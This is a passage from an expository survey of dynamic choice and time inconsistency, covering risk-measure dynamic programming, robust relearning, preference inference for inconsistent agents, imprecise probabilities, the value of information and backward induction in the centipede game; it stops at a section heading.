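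*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the objective is the average of the worst outcomes, dynamic programming over a grid of risk levels can return the wrong policy, however fine the grid is. In the paper's counterexample, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the second state it receives 10. In the first it can take 0, or gamble on a 60 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 40 percent chance of losing 50. Over the worst half of outcomes, taking 0 averages 0 and gambling averages −14. The best possible score is 0, but the algorithm calculates 4.

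CVaR equals the lowest average that an imaginary opponent could produce by making outcomes up to 1/α times as likely. A real policy fixes the agent's action first, and the opponent then chooses the worst probabilities for it. The algorithm's error comes from letting the agent see those probabilities before it acts. If the opponent makes the first state certain, the agent gambles for an average of 40. If the opponent gives that state less than a 60 percent chance, the agent takes the 0 there and gets 10 the rest of the time. The opponent does best by choosing 60 percent, which leaves the agent with 4.

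For a fixed policy, the order doesn't matter and the calculation is exact. Hau and colleagues also examined value at risk, which is the highest threshold that outcomes fall below with probability at most α, and entropic value at risk, which gives the imaginary opponent more freedom than CVaR does.

| Measure | Is tracking the risk level exact for a fixed policy? | Is it exact for finding the best policy? |
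|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Yes | No |
| Entropic value at risk | Only with a formula that Hau and colleagues corrected | No |
| Value at risk | Yes | Yes |

Value at risk avoids the problem because its formula maximizes over both the risk levels and the actions, so the program can choose them in either order. For CVaR, adding the reward so far to the state is still exact.

Researchers had also hoped that tracking the risk level would produce a single policy that works for every degree of caution. Godbout and Durand constructed a problem in which no policy that tracks the risk level is best at every starting level, whatever algorithm is used. They recommend training a separate policy for each level.

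### Measuring risk at every step

In *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2010), Ruszczynski keeps Bellman's equation and changes the objective. He replaces the expected value of the next state with a risk measure, such as CVaR, at every step. The result is a nested risk measure. In the coin problem, the agent works backwards. After a lost toss, 4 is better than 0, so the choice is worth 4. Before the toss, the worse half of the outcomes, 10 and 4, is 4. The agent plans to take the 4 and later does so.

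The drawback is that a nested risk measure differs from the CVaR of the total. It gives the plan to gamble a score of 0, although the worst half of that plan's outcomes averages 5. The gap can grow with the number of steps. Suppose an agent tosses ten fair coins that each pay 1 or 0. The worst half of each toss's outcomes is 0, so the nested score is 0, a total that has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. The worst half of the distribution of totals averages about 3.8. A designer who wanted to limit bad totals could end up with an agent that guards against very unlikely runs of bad luck.

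Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel (2008), in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, argue that using Bellman's principle determines how an objective can account for risk. Some cautious objectives satisfy the principle without nesting. For example, an agent can maximise the expected value of −e^(−*bX*), where *X* is total reward and a higher *b* means more caution. Any reward already received multiplies the value of every remaining option by the same positive number, so the ranking of those options never changes. This objective is ordinary expected utility, which satisfies independence, but it can't represent a concern with the worst half of outcomes.

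### Looking for an equilibrium

A designer can also leave the objective unchanged and make the agent a sophisticated planner. Skalse and Abate define resolute, naive and sophisticated planners for reinforcement learning. In their gym example, a resolute policy joins and exercises, a naive one joins and goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins. In the coin problem, a sophisticated agent predicts that it will take the 4, so it has to accept a score of 4. It would give something up to remove the sure 4, as a person would for a timer.

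All three kinds of policy provably exist whenever every run ends within a fixed number of steps. But two sophisticated policies can assign different values to the same action, and a policy that follows each of them half the time may not be sophisticated. An algorithm therefore can't find every sophisticated policy by maximising a single table of values, though this works for the other two kinds.

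If a decision problem has no final step, an equilibrium may not exist unless the agent can randomise, even with finitely many states. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) adds a bonus for unpredictable choices to the agent's objective, which helps to show that an equilibrium exists and to compute it. For agents that act continuously, *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning equilibria as "very limited".

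### Several discount rates at once

Hyperbolic discounting is equivalent to averaging over many constant discount rates, as in the earlier example of rewards that disappear at an unknown rate. An agent can therefore use Bellman's equation to learn the value of a fixed policy at each rate, then average the results.

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to weekly discount factors of 1 and 0.5, and can choose between a reward of 10 now and 12 next week. The later reward is worth 12 with a factor of 1 and 6 with a factor of 0.5, or 9 on average, so the agent takes the 10. If both rewards were four weeks further away, it would plan to wait, like the earlier hyperbolic discounter, even though discounting with either factor alone is consistent.

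The agent also has to average the values of one policy, not the best value at each discount rate. In the choice between 10 now and 12 next week, the best values at the two rates are 12 and 10, which average 11. Taking the 10 is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, so no policy is worth 11. Like Chow's algorithm, averaging the best values lets the agent pick a different action for each case when it can only take one.

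### Rebuilding the worst case from new data

In many applications the agent doesn't know how its environment works. A robust method considers a range of possible probabilities and looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. Bellman's equation still works if that range is rectangular. Chávez and Li point out that such robust problems are closely related to nested risk measures.

Rectangularity does not help if the agent builds a new range each time it receives data. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) gives an example with two states, high and low. The agent thinks the probability of high is between 0.3 and 0.7, and it expects a signal that is four times as likely in the high state. If the signal comes, Bayes' rule turns the range into 0.63 to 0.90. A risky option pays 1 in the high state and −1 in the low one, so its worst-case average payoff is 2 × 0.63 − 1 = 0.26, and the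 agent plans to take a safe 0.3 instead.

When the signal arrives, the agent uses its best estimate, now 0.8, to build a new range of 0.7 to 0.9. The risky option's worst case is now 0.4, so the agent abandons the plan. The agent had planned for this signal and updated its best estimate by Bayes' rule. The plan failed because the new range leaves out probabilities between 0.63 and 0.7, which the evidence had not ruled out.

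A statistician will want the range to narrow as data accumulate. Yanç proves that, if the agent can receive evidence of every kind, however weak, no method that starts with real uncertainty can both narrow its range to the truth and always agree with its earlier ranges. The agent can still plan as a sophisticated planner, but the program must then calculate separate values for the range held at each date. With 100 dates, that takes about 50 times as much work as using one range throughout. Yanç's alternative is to allow only ways of rebuilding the range that never conflict with earlier ranges, which means giving up some of the narrowing. The paper uses retail scanner data to gauge how large the effect might be, but does not claim to show that rebuilding ranges changed any real firm's prices.

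### Inferring what inconsistent people want

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Most methods assume that the person plans consistently apart from random errors. If someone smokes every day but wishes they could stop, a program that makes this assumption may infer that they want to smoke.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers an agent's preferences while allowing that the agent may be a consistent planner or a naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, and may hold false beliefs. In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and eats there. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. If Alice is naive, her route suggests that she values the cafe more, but not by enough to resist the donuts once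 they are close.

The program was then given the trips of someone who ate at the donut shop twice and made Beth's detour to the cafe once. It estimated a 0.59 probability that this person preferred the cafe, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54 percent judged that the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues take this as support for their program, but 54 percent is close to an even split, and the judges may have been wrong. When the person's beliefs were unknown, both the program and the human judges rated temptation a less likely explanation than ignorance or a simple preference. For instance, the person might not have known that a nearer donut shop was open.

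More observations may not reveal which rewards a person has. Suppose an observer knows that someone is a sophisticated planner who discounts by 1/(1 + *t*). The person usually doesn't join the gym and, when they do, usually doesn't exercise. The rewards in Skalse and Abate's example, −1 for joining, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits, predict this behaviour, but so do rewards of −1, −1 and 0, because both sets make exercising worth −1 to someone already at the gym. A consistent planner with a discount factor of 0.9 would join and exercise with the first set of rewards but stay at home with the second. An adviser who relied on the observations alone therefore couldn't tell whether to recommend the gym.

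Skalse and Abate prove that this difficulty arises in almost any environment where every run has to end. Even unlimited observations of a person don't determine what a consistent planner with the same goals should do, unless both discount the first step of delay equally. Watching the person in several environments can narrow the possibilities. In the gym example, the observer could offer to hold the person to exercising if they join. With the first set of rewards, the offer is worth 1 and they would accept. With the second, it is worth −1.5 and they would refuse. This assumes that people accept such offers only when they want to be bound. Carrera's gym members give some reason to doubt that, since half of them also accepted contracts to exercise less.

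## Can it be rational to refuse sure gains or free information?

A program that infers people's goals from their choices has to assume that they have definite beliefs and preferences. But sometimes people's evidence is too thin to justify any particular probability, or two options are too different to rank. Over a series of choices, either problem can lead them to turn down money they could have had for certain.

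### A range instead of a probability

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Many philosophers think the evidence doesn't support any single probability that the next object will be toothpaste, so you should have an imprecise credence, which is a degree of belief given by a range of probabilities, such as 10 to 80 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares this to a committee whose members each have a definite probability and together represent your beliefs.

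You don't always need a range of probabilities when you have little evidence. You know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50 percent is clearly about right. The stranger's bag is different because nothing about it makes one number more natural than another.

Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent would never have imprecise credences. Let H be some claim, for example that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Someone offers you bet A and, right after you answer, bet B. You know in advance that both offers are coming, you learn nothing about H in between, and you care only about money. If you take both, you win one and lose the other, for a sure gain of $5. If you refuse both, you get nothing. Elga concludes that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both.

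Anyone with a single probability *p* for H meets this requirement. Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* on average and bet B is worth 25*p* − 10, so A is worth taking if *p* is below 60 percent and B if *p* is above 40 percent. At least one of these is always true. But if your probability for H ranges from 10 to 80 percent, bet A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50 and bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10. It seems natural that you may take or leave each bet, which would allow you to refuse both.

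Isaac Levi accepted this consequence. He thought that people need not use the same probability from their range in two different decisions. Elga finds this implausible, but admits that he has no further argument and can only ask readers to imagine someone refusing both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the usual rule against choosing an option that is worse in every case doesn't settle the matter, because you never choose directly between taking both bets and taking neither.

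### Choosing with a range

Whether you may refuse both bets depends on your decision rule. Levi's rule allows any option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability in your range. Maximin picks the option whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. The cautious bettors in Ellsberg's urn example choose this way.

Bets A and B each fail the maximin test on their own, because their worst expected values are −$5 and −$7.50. But if you reason backwards, you will take both. If you have taken bet A, adding bet B guarantees $5, while stopping has a worst expected value of −$5, so you will take bet B. If you have refused bet A, you will refuse bet B too and end with nothing. You therefore take bet A, because it leads to $5 rather than $0.

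Elga originally claimed that this kind of rule could allow you to refuse both offers. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he withdrew the claim and conceded that maximin escapes his argument. Chandler proved that maximin escapes it whatever your range is, as long as you foresee both offers and expect to keep following the rule. He also proved that Levi's rule can let you refuse both even under those conditions.

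| Rule | Bets taken with a range of 10 to 80 percent, if you foresee both offers |
|---|---|
| Any option that is best by some probability in the range | Either, both or neither |
| Best worst case (maximin) | Both |
| Best best case | Bet A only |
| Act on the midpoint, 45 percent | Both |

The midpoint rule avoids the problem by making you bet much as you would with a single probability. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range of probabilities. Under this rule, a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste is worth exactly $45 to you. If the evidence can't justify a probability of exactly 45 percent, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of exactly $45.

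Foresight doesn't help if bet B comes as a surprise, and someone using maximin will then refuse bet A and later bet B. But we have already seen that losing money to a better-informed trader need not be irrational, and the same applies to missing a gain you could not have foreseen.

### Letting one choice settle the next

You could keep each bet optional, as Levi does, but make your two choices fit together by letting the first narrow your range of probabilities. If you refuse bet A, you drop every probability below 60 percent, since bet A has positive expected value at those probabilities. Bet B then has an expected value of at least $5, so you take it.

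Elga objects to the view that choices narrow your range of probabilities. Suppose your range for rain is wide enough that you could reasonably wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket. On this view, putting on the poncho should make you confident that it will rain, and putting on the jacket should make you confident that it won't. But you have learned nothing about the weather.

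Sarah Moss proposes that when you decide, you identify with one probability in your range and act on it. If you refuse bet A because you identify with 70 percent, and still identify with 70 percent a moment later, you will take bet B. This describes well what it is like to make up your mind. But your evidence fits 20 percent as well as 70, so you could change your mind between the two offers and refuse both. To rule this out, you need a reason to stick with 70 percent, which the evidence doesn't provide.

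You could instead refuse bet A while planning to take bet B, and then carry out that plan without changing your beliefs. Elga replies by comparing two situations in which a woman called Sally is offered bet B. In one she has already refused bet A, and in the other she was never offered it. Her beliefs and the amounts she can still win or lose are the same in both. Since she cares only about money, he argues, rationality can't require her to take the bet in one situation and allow her to refuse it in the other. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors.

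The argument about Sally depends on separability, which resolute planners reject. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. One of their examples uses maximin and does not require rejecting separability, so the two bets don't show that a rational agent must have a single probability. If Elga is right that nobody should refuse both bets, however, the bets do count against combining Levi's permissive rule with separability.

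### Holidays, coffee and Abraham

A gap in your preferences can have the same effect as a gap in your beliefs. In a puzzle by the philosopher Brian Hedden, you can't rank two holidays, a safari and a scuba trip. You don't consider them equally good either, because adding $50 to one would not make you prefer it to the other. Economists call such preferences incomplete. On Monday you put $50 in the box with the safari tickets or the box with the scuba tickets, and on Tuesday you choose a box.

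Suppose you put the $50 in the box with the safari. On Tuesday you have to choose between the safari with $50 and the scuba trip without it. You have no preference, so it seems you may take the scuba trip. But you could have had both the scuba trip and the $50 by putting the money in the other box.

Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, sets out the puzzle as three claims that can't all be true: rational preferences can be incomplete, you may choose any option if you don't prefer another available option to it, and you may not take the box without the money. He rejects the second claim. Hedden seems to favour allowing you to take the box without the money, and Elga's view of belief suggests denying that rational preferences can be incomplete.

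Broome's Abraham loses out in a similar way if he sets out for the mountain and then turns back. Gustafsson's money pump against incomplete preferences has the same structure. You hold a safari with $50, and a trader offers to swap it for the scuba trip, and then the scuba trip for a safari without the $50. You could reasonably accept both offers and lose $50. Most money pumps rely on offers that the agent prefers to accept, but here you could just as reasonably refuse. Gustafsson's pump therefore shows only that incomplete preferences permit the loss, which makes it a weaker objection than the pump against circular preferences.

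*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* argues that someone who loses out in this way isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose two people each have to choose today between the scuba trip and the safari, with no money added to either.

- Ann holds the scuba trip. Yesterday she took it instead of a safari with $50.
- Ben holds the safari. Yesterday he took it instead of a scuba trip with $50.

If Ann switches to the safari, she ends up with something worse than she could have had yesterday, and so does Ben if he switches to the scuba trip. A rule against such losses would therefore require Ann to keep the scuba trip and Ben to keep the safari. But they face the same two options with the same values, so nothing about the options could make scuba the more rational choice for one of them and the safari for the other. The article concludes that we should give up the rule, and that letting yesterday's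 options count is a form of the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of letting an unrecoverable past expense affect your decision.

This seems too strict, because Ann may have made up her mind yesterday. Ruth Chang, whose suggestion Bradley develops, holds that when reasons leave a choice open, you can commit yourself to one option and so give yourself a reason to prefer it. Elga's objection about the poncho is much less troubling here, because you don't have to adjust your wants to evidence the way you have to adjust your beliefs. Choosing to become a scuba diver can change what you want from a holiday, whereas putting on a poncho can't give you evidence about the weather. So Ann has a reason to refuse the swap if she committed herself to scuba, but merely having chosen it yesterday gives her no such reason.

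### Why free evidence should help

Elga qualified his concession by noting that maximin sometimes requires you to pay to avoid relevant information. This is strange by comparison with expected utility maximisation, which never requires it. In the standard argument, published in 1967, the statistician I. J. Good showed that if you maximise expected utility and can get evidence for free before you choose, you should expect to do at least as well by looking at it first, and better if some result would change your choice.

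Suppose you are planning a party, and rain and dry weather are equally likely. An outdoor party is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. An indoor party is worth 6 either way. Without a forecast, the outdoor party is worth 5 on average, so you choose indoors and get 6.

Now someone offers you a free forecast that is right 80 percent of the time, whether the weather turns out dry or rainy. If it predicts dry weather, going outdoors is worth 8, so you go. If it predicts rain, going outdoors is worth 2, so you stay in and get 6. The two forecasts are equally likely, so listening is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 6 = 7.

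The general proof works in the same way. For each possible result of looking, take the expected utility of the best option given that result. Good's theorem states that

the average of these best values ≥ the best expected utility available without looking.

You can always look and then do what you would have done anyway. That plan has the same expected value as choosing now, because your present probabilities are the average of the ones you expect to have. (In the example, an 80 percent and a 20 percent chance of dry weather average to 50 percent.) After each result, you will change your choice only for something better, so looking can't lower the expected value.

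Good's proof assumes that looking is free, doesn't change your options, and doesn't affect you in other ways, such as by worrying you. It also assumes that your later self will update by Bayes' rule and then maximize expected utility by your current values. If your later self does something else, Good's conclusion can fail.

### Three ways for information to hurt

Dilation happens when learning something widens your range of probabilities. In some cases you know in advance that this will happen whatever you learn. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first formal study of dilation in 1993. In 2010 Roger White described an example with a coin, which we can combine with the stranger's bag.

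Your probability that the next object is toothpaste ranges from 10 to 80 percent. A friend who knows what the object is writes "toothpaste" on one side of a fair coin and "not toothpaste" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. She covers the heads and tails markings so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses the coin. Before you see how it lands, your probability of heads is exactly 50 percent.

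If you see "toothpaste", the coin has landed heads exactly when the next object is toothpaste, so your probability for heads must now match your probability for toothpaste. The toss was fair whatever the object is, so you learn nothing about the bag from seeing the word. Your range for toothpaste stays at 10 to 80 percent, and your range for heads becomes the same. If you see "not toothpaste", your range for heads becomes 20 to 90 percent. Either way, looking replaces a precise probability for heads with a wide range.

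Suppose you can bet on a fair coin, winning $15 on heads and losing $10 on tails. Before you look at the coin, the bet is worth $2.50. After you look, its worst expected value is −$7.50 if you see "toothpaste" and −$5 if you see "not toothpaste". If you use maximin, you will refuse the bet in either case, so you would pay up to $2.50 beforehand to bet without seeing the coin.

White took dilation as an objection to imprecise credences, while James Joyce has defended it. The widening is easy to defend, because once you see the word, whether the coin landed heads depends on what is in the bag, and you know very little about the bag. Refusing a good bet is harder to defend. Taking the bet whichever word came up would be worth $2.50 on average by every probability in your range. If toothpaste is unlikely, for example, the bet is bad when "toothpaste" shows but very good when "not toothpaste"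 shows. A resolute planner could therefore look at the coin and bet anyway. Maximin leads to the loss because it uses a different worst case for each word.

Attitudes to risk can also make people avoid evidence. Wakker showed in 1988 that violating independence can lead to a preference for choosing without free information, and Buchak argued in 2010 that it can be rational for someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes to refuse it. Use her risk-weighted theory, with the squared probabilities from the Allais example, to value the party. If the forecast is dry, going outdoors is worth 0.8² × 10 = 6.4, so you will go out. But before you hear the forecast, there is a 10 percent chance that it will be wrongly dry and you will end up in the rain. There is a 90 percent chance of getting at least 6 and a 40 percent chance of getting 10, so listening is worth

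0.9² × 6 + 0.4² × 4 = 5.5.

That is less than the 6 you are sure to get if you don't listen, so you refuse the forecast. You are worried about being misled, a risk Buchak thinks a cautious person may reasonably want to avoid.

Present bias is the remaining case. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed in 2000 that someone with present bias may choose to stay ignorant in order to restrain a later self. Suppose smoking a cigarette tonight is worth 4 and will do later harm that is equally likely to be 6 or 14. Your β is one half, so tonight you count the harm at half its size. If you don't find out which it is, you expect a harm of 10, count it as 5, and don't smoke.

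If you find out that the harm is 6, you will count it as 3 and smoke. Judged this morning, when the pleasure and the harm are both still to come, that is a loss of 2. If you find out that the harm is 14, you won't smoke, but you wouldn't have smoked without the information either. Finding out therefore leaves you worse off by 1 on average. Health information can also help present-biased people. If the harm were either 1 or 17, finding out that it was 1 would lead you to smoke, which would be a gain of 3 as judged this morning. Information hurts here only when it might show that the harm is between 4 and 8, which is bad enough that this morning you would want to abstain, but not bad enough to stop you tonight.

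### A sensible precaution?

In all three cases, the information does harm only through the choice you would make after getting it. If you could bind yourself to a plan, you would have no reason to refuse the information, since at worst you could plan to ignore it. You could look at the coin and bet regardless of what it shows, listen to the forecast and stay indoors, or learn how harmful smoking is and smoke only if the harm is below 4. Refusing information is therefore a form of precommitment, but a crude one, because it also gives up any benefit the information could have brought.

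Given what you predict you would do, refusing is sensible, just as buying the timer is sensible for a sophisticated planner. Whether refusing reveals an irrationality depends on what makes it necessary. The smoker is guarding against a lapse that she will probably regret. The cautious party planner weighs risks in the same way before and after the forecast, so she has no lapse to guard against. Staying indoors without the forecast gives her exactly what her best plan with it would give her, so by her own standards she loses nothing by refusing. The person who refuses to look at the coin could also have used the same decision rule throughout, but she would pay up to $2.50 to avoid information she could safely have ignored, which is harder to excuse.

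Hill argues that people who are cautious about unknown probabilities never need to refuse information that is truly free. He returns to his example of an investor in a drug company, who knows only that a trial has a one-third chance of a regular result. Suppose she expects to learn whether the result was regular, and someone offers to tell her whether it was bad.

If someone offered free information thinks it will add to what she already expects to learn, she will know the result exactly, and Hill's theorem implies that she will never have reason to refuse. If she thinks it will replace what she expected to learn, she may refuse. In one example, accepting changes her probability for a regular result from exactly one third to a range of about 13 to 80 percent. Hill argues that refusing is reasonable in this case because accepting means giving up the news she would otherwise have received.

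His theorem covers people who are dynamically consistent in his sense, and whose beliefs may therefore depend on whether they have agreed to receive information. He thinks the usual argument is mistaken because it uses the same beliefs to evaluate both options. He points out that someone deciding whether to buy property insurance should use the probability of damage given each choice, since the two may differ.

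Hill's condition has an odd result in the coin case. Once you have agreed to look, and expect to learn only which word came up, it requires your beliefs to have the rectangular form described in the section on ambiguity. If you keep your range for toothpaste after seeing either word, you must think, before you look, that the chance of heads on a coin you know is fair could be anywhere from 15 to 85 percent. If you want to keep the chance of heads at 50 percent, you must settle on a single probability for toothpaste. Elga's objection about the poncho applies to both changes, because agreeing to look gives you no evidence about the coin or the bag. Nor does it change how the coin landed, whereas insurance may make a homeowner careless and so raise the risk of damage.

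## Is it sound to reason backwards from choices one never expects to face?

A sophisticated planner decides what to do now by predicting what it would do later, including at nodes it will never reach if it chooses well. It assumes that it would still choose rationally at such a node, even though only an irrational move could have taken it there. Philosophers and economists call this difficulty the backward induction paradox, and they mostly discuss it using a two-player game.

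### A game that should end at once

The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in the early 1980s. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) uses these payoffs, shown here for a game with two turns each.

| Who stops the game | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at her first turn | 2 | 1 |
| Bob, at his first turn | 1 | 4 |
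| Ann, at her second turn | 4 | 3 |
| Bob, at his second turn | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody | 6 | 5 |

Bob would stop at his last turn, because 6 is more than 5. Ann would expect this to leave her with 3, so she would stop at her second turn and take 4. That would leave Bob with 3, so he would stop at his first turn and take 4, leaving Ann with 1. Ann therefore stops at once and takes 2, although both players would get more if they reached her second turn.

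But Bob has a turn only if Ann has continued, which is irrational according to this argument. Suppose he concludes that she will continue again with probability *q*. Continuing gets him 3 if she then stops and 6 if she doesn't, so he should continue if *q* is above one third. Ann can predict this. If Bob would continue, she will get 4 by continuing instead of 2 by stopping, so continuing is sensible. But then her continuing is no sign of irrationality, and Bob has no reason to expect her to do it again. He should stop, which leaves her with 1, so she should have stopped after all.

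The economist Ken Binmore made this objection in 1987, and Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made a similar one two years later about players who meet a fixed number of times and can cooperate or cheat at each meeting. They argued that the players can't use backward induction, because a surprising move might end their belief in each other's rationality. Binmore later wrote that most people had come to accept that rational players need not follow backward induction after someone has departed from it.

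### What Bob should believe after a surprise

In their lecture notes, Pacuit and Roy give Bob two possible explanations for Ann's move in a similar game. Either she made a mistake, or she moved rationally but doubts that he is rational. In both cases, the players no longer have common knowledge of rationality, in which everyone knows that all the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The economist Philip Reny raised the same problem in the late 1980s. If rational players would stop at once, they can't still share a belief that everyone is rational once Bob has to move.

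Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, concludes that whether a choice is rational depends both on what a player believes now and on how they would revise those beliefs after a surprise. If Bob decides that Ann is careless, he may continue. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) examine players who keep believing that others are rational for as long as the others' moves allow it. If Bob reasons this way, he could think that Ann expected him to continue and planned to take 4 at her next turn. He would then stop before she could, so Ann should stop at once. In Perea (2004), *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, the surprised player changes his beliefs about what the other wants as little as possible, which also leads to backward induction.

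These are all reasonable responses to a stranger's odd move, and assuming that both players are rational does not determine which one Bob should use. *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information* (Clausing, 2004) shows that even a true common belief in rationality before the game does not imply backward induction. Deriving it also requires a condition on what players believe later.

Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome. His proof assumes that players would choose rationally at every node, including those they know they won't reach. Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, disputed the result. Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, shows that Aumann and Stalnaker mean different things by "if Bob had to move".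 Aumann supposes that Bob would keep his beliefs about what Ann will do next, while Stalnaker allows Bob's surprise at having to move to change them.

In his 1998 paper, Aumann avoids the question by assuming only that, at the start, it is common knowledge that players will choose rationally at nodes they actually reach. Suppose that, under this assumption, the game could get as far as Ann's second turn but no further. At his first turn, Bob would know that she would stop next and leave him with 3, so he would stop and take 4, and the game would never reach her second turn. The same reasoning rules out every turn except Ann's first. This proof is valid, but it doesn't show what would happen if Ann continued. Knowledge can't be false, so if it is common knowledge that she will choose rationally, the surprise that worries the critics can't happen. Binmore himself accepted in *Interpreting Knowledge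 in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

### What people do

People rarely stop at the first move of a centipede game. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had students play for sums that doubled at every move. The first player could take 40 cents and leave the other 10, or pass. The second could then take 80 cents and leave 20, or pass, and so on. Across all versions, the first player stopped immediately in only 37 of 662 games, and in 23 games nobody stopped.

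These students were not necessarily making a mistake. In the four-move version, passing gives the first player 20 cents if the second player stops, and at least $1.60 if the second player passes. Passing therefore pays more on average than the 40 cents from stopping immediately if the second player passes more than one time in seven. McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results by supposing that a few players, about one in twenty, are altruists who always pass. Selfish players who know this can work out by backward induction that they have a reason to pass early on.

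Chess players are used to reasoning backwards. In *Field Centipedes* (2009), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that when chess players at tournaments played the centipede game against each other, 69 percent of games ended at the first move, and every grandmaster who moved first stopped there. In the laboratory, students stopped at the first move in 3 percent of games against other students but 30 percent of games against chess players. Playing against a chess player doesn't make a student better at backward induction, so the difference must come from what the students expected their opponents to do.

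Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found almost the opposite in *Checkmate* (2011). Their chess players stopped at the first move about 4 percent of the time, and none of the 16 grandmasters did. The same players also took part in a race to 100, in which two people take turns adding a number to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. If each number must be between 1 and 9, a player can force a win by leaving the total at 90, and therefore also at 80, 70 and so on. Many of the chess players worked this out, but those who did well were not noticeably more likely to stop early in the centipede game. Reasoning backwards in the centipede game requires a forecast of the other player's choices, whereas a player in a winning position in the race to 100 can win whatever the opponent does.

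Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, asked players what they expected their opponents to do. Players were less likely to choose the most profitable move, given those expectations, in the ordinary game than in a version where continuing did not increase the total payoff. Some may have cared about the joint gain. The experiments are therefore good evidence that common knowledge of selfish rationality is rare, but they can't show what players who had it should do.

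### A weaker assumption

Rabinowicz (1998), in *Grappling With the Centipede*, defends backward induction for problems he calls BI-terminating, in which every move that backward induction prescribes ends the problem. The centipede game is one, because the prescribed move is always to stop. In these problems, it is enough to assume that players stay rational, and keep trusting in later rationality, at nodes that rational moves can reach, whatever they believe after an irrational move.

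Suppose it is rational for Ann to continue at her first turn. Then Bob still trusts her when he has to move. Suppose it is rational for him to continue too. Ann will then trust him to take 6 at the last turn, so she will stop and take 4. That leaves Bob with 3 when he could have had 4, so it is not rational for him to continue. He will stop, which leaves Ann with 1 when she could have had 2, so it is not rational for her to continue either. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (Broome and Rabinowicz 1999) also concludes that the argument for stopping at the first move is valid.

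This escapes the paradox by assuming that if it were rational for Ann to continue, Bob would still trust her. That is a strong assumption if Bob is a stranger who can't see her reasons, but a more reasonable one if the same person makes all the choices, since she can usually remember why she made the earlier ones.

The earlier example of a coupon for one film is a one-person centipede game. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and you count later ones at half their value. As a sophisticated planner, you take the first because you predict that you would otherwise take the second. But if you reach the second Saturday with the coupon, you have just resisted temptation, which might suggest that you can do it again. On the first Saturday, waiting is worth 6.5 to you if you will hold out to the end and 2.5 if you will give in next week, so it is better than taking 3 now if the chance of holding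 out is more than one in eight.

If you are certain how strong your present bias is, Rabinowicz's argument rules out this hope. Waiting could be rational only if you would still choose rationally next week, and if you did, you would use the coupon then. If you are unsure how strong the bias is, like the people in Bénabou and Tirole's model of willpower, holding out once is evidence about your preferences, and you may be right to wait.

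### A dean who keeps asking

The paradox also affects money pumps. Gustafsson's professor prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. As we saw, if she knows about the dean's three offers in advance, she makes one swap and then stops. But this works only because the dean stops making offers as soon as she refuses one.

Rabinowicz makes the exploiter persistent in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). Suppose the dean will meet her three times and repeat any offer she has refused. For simplicity, she pays only for the swap back to a full professorship, which costs $20. Her final post depends only on how many swaps she makes.

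| Swaps | Final post |
|---|---|
| None | Full professor |
| One | Assistant professor |
| Two | Associate professor |
| Three | Full professor, $20 poorer |

She prefers each row to the one above it. At the last meeting she will accept whatever the dean offers. She knows this at the second meeting, so she accepts there too, because accepting means one more swap in total than refusing. She accepts at the first meeting for the same reason. She makes all three swaps and pays $20 for the post she started with, even though she foresaw all of this. Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for any number of meetings.

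But this pump is not BI-terminating, since more offers follow whether she accepts or refuses. *Money-Pump Arguments* shows how she could escape. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would foolishly refuse the other two and remain an assistant professor, but that if she refused it, she would choose sensibly afterwards and become an associate professor. She prefers the second outcome, so she refuses and keeps her money. Accepting would be irrational, and she predicts foolish refusals only after that irrational move, so her beliefs are consistent with Rabinowicz's weaker assumption.

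### Paying at the start

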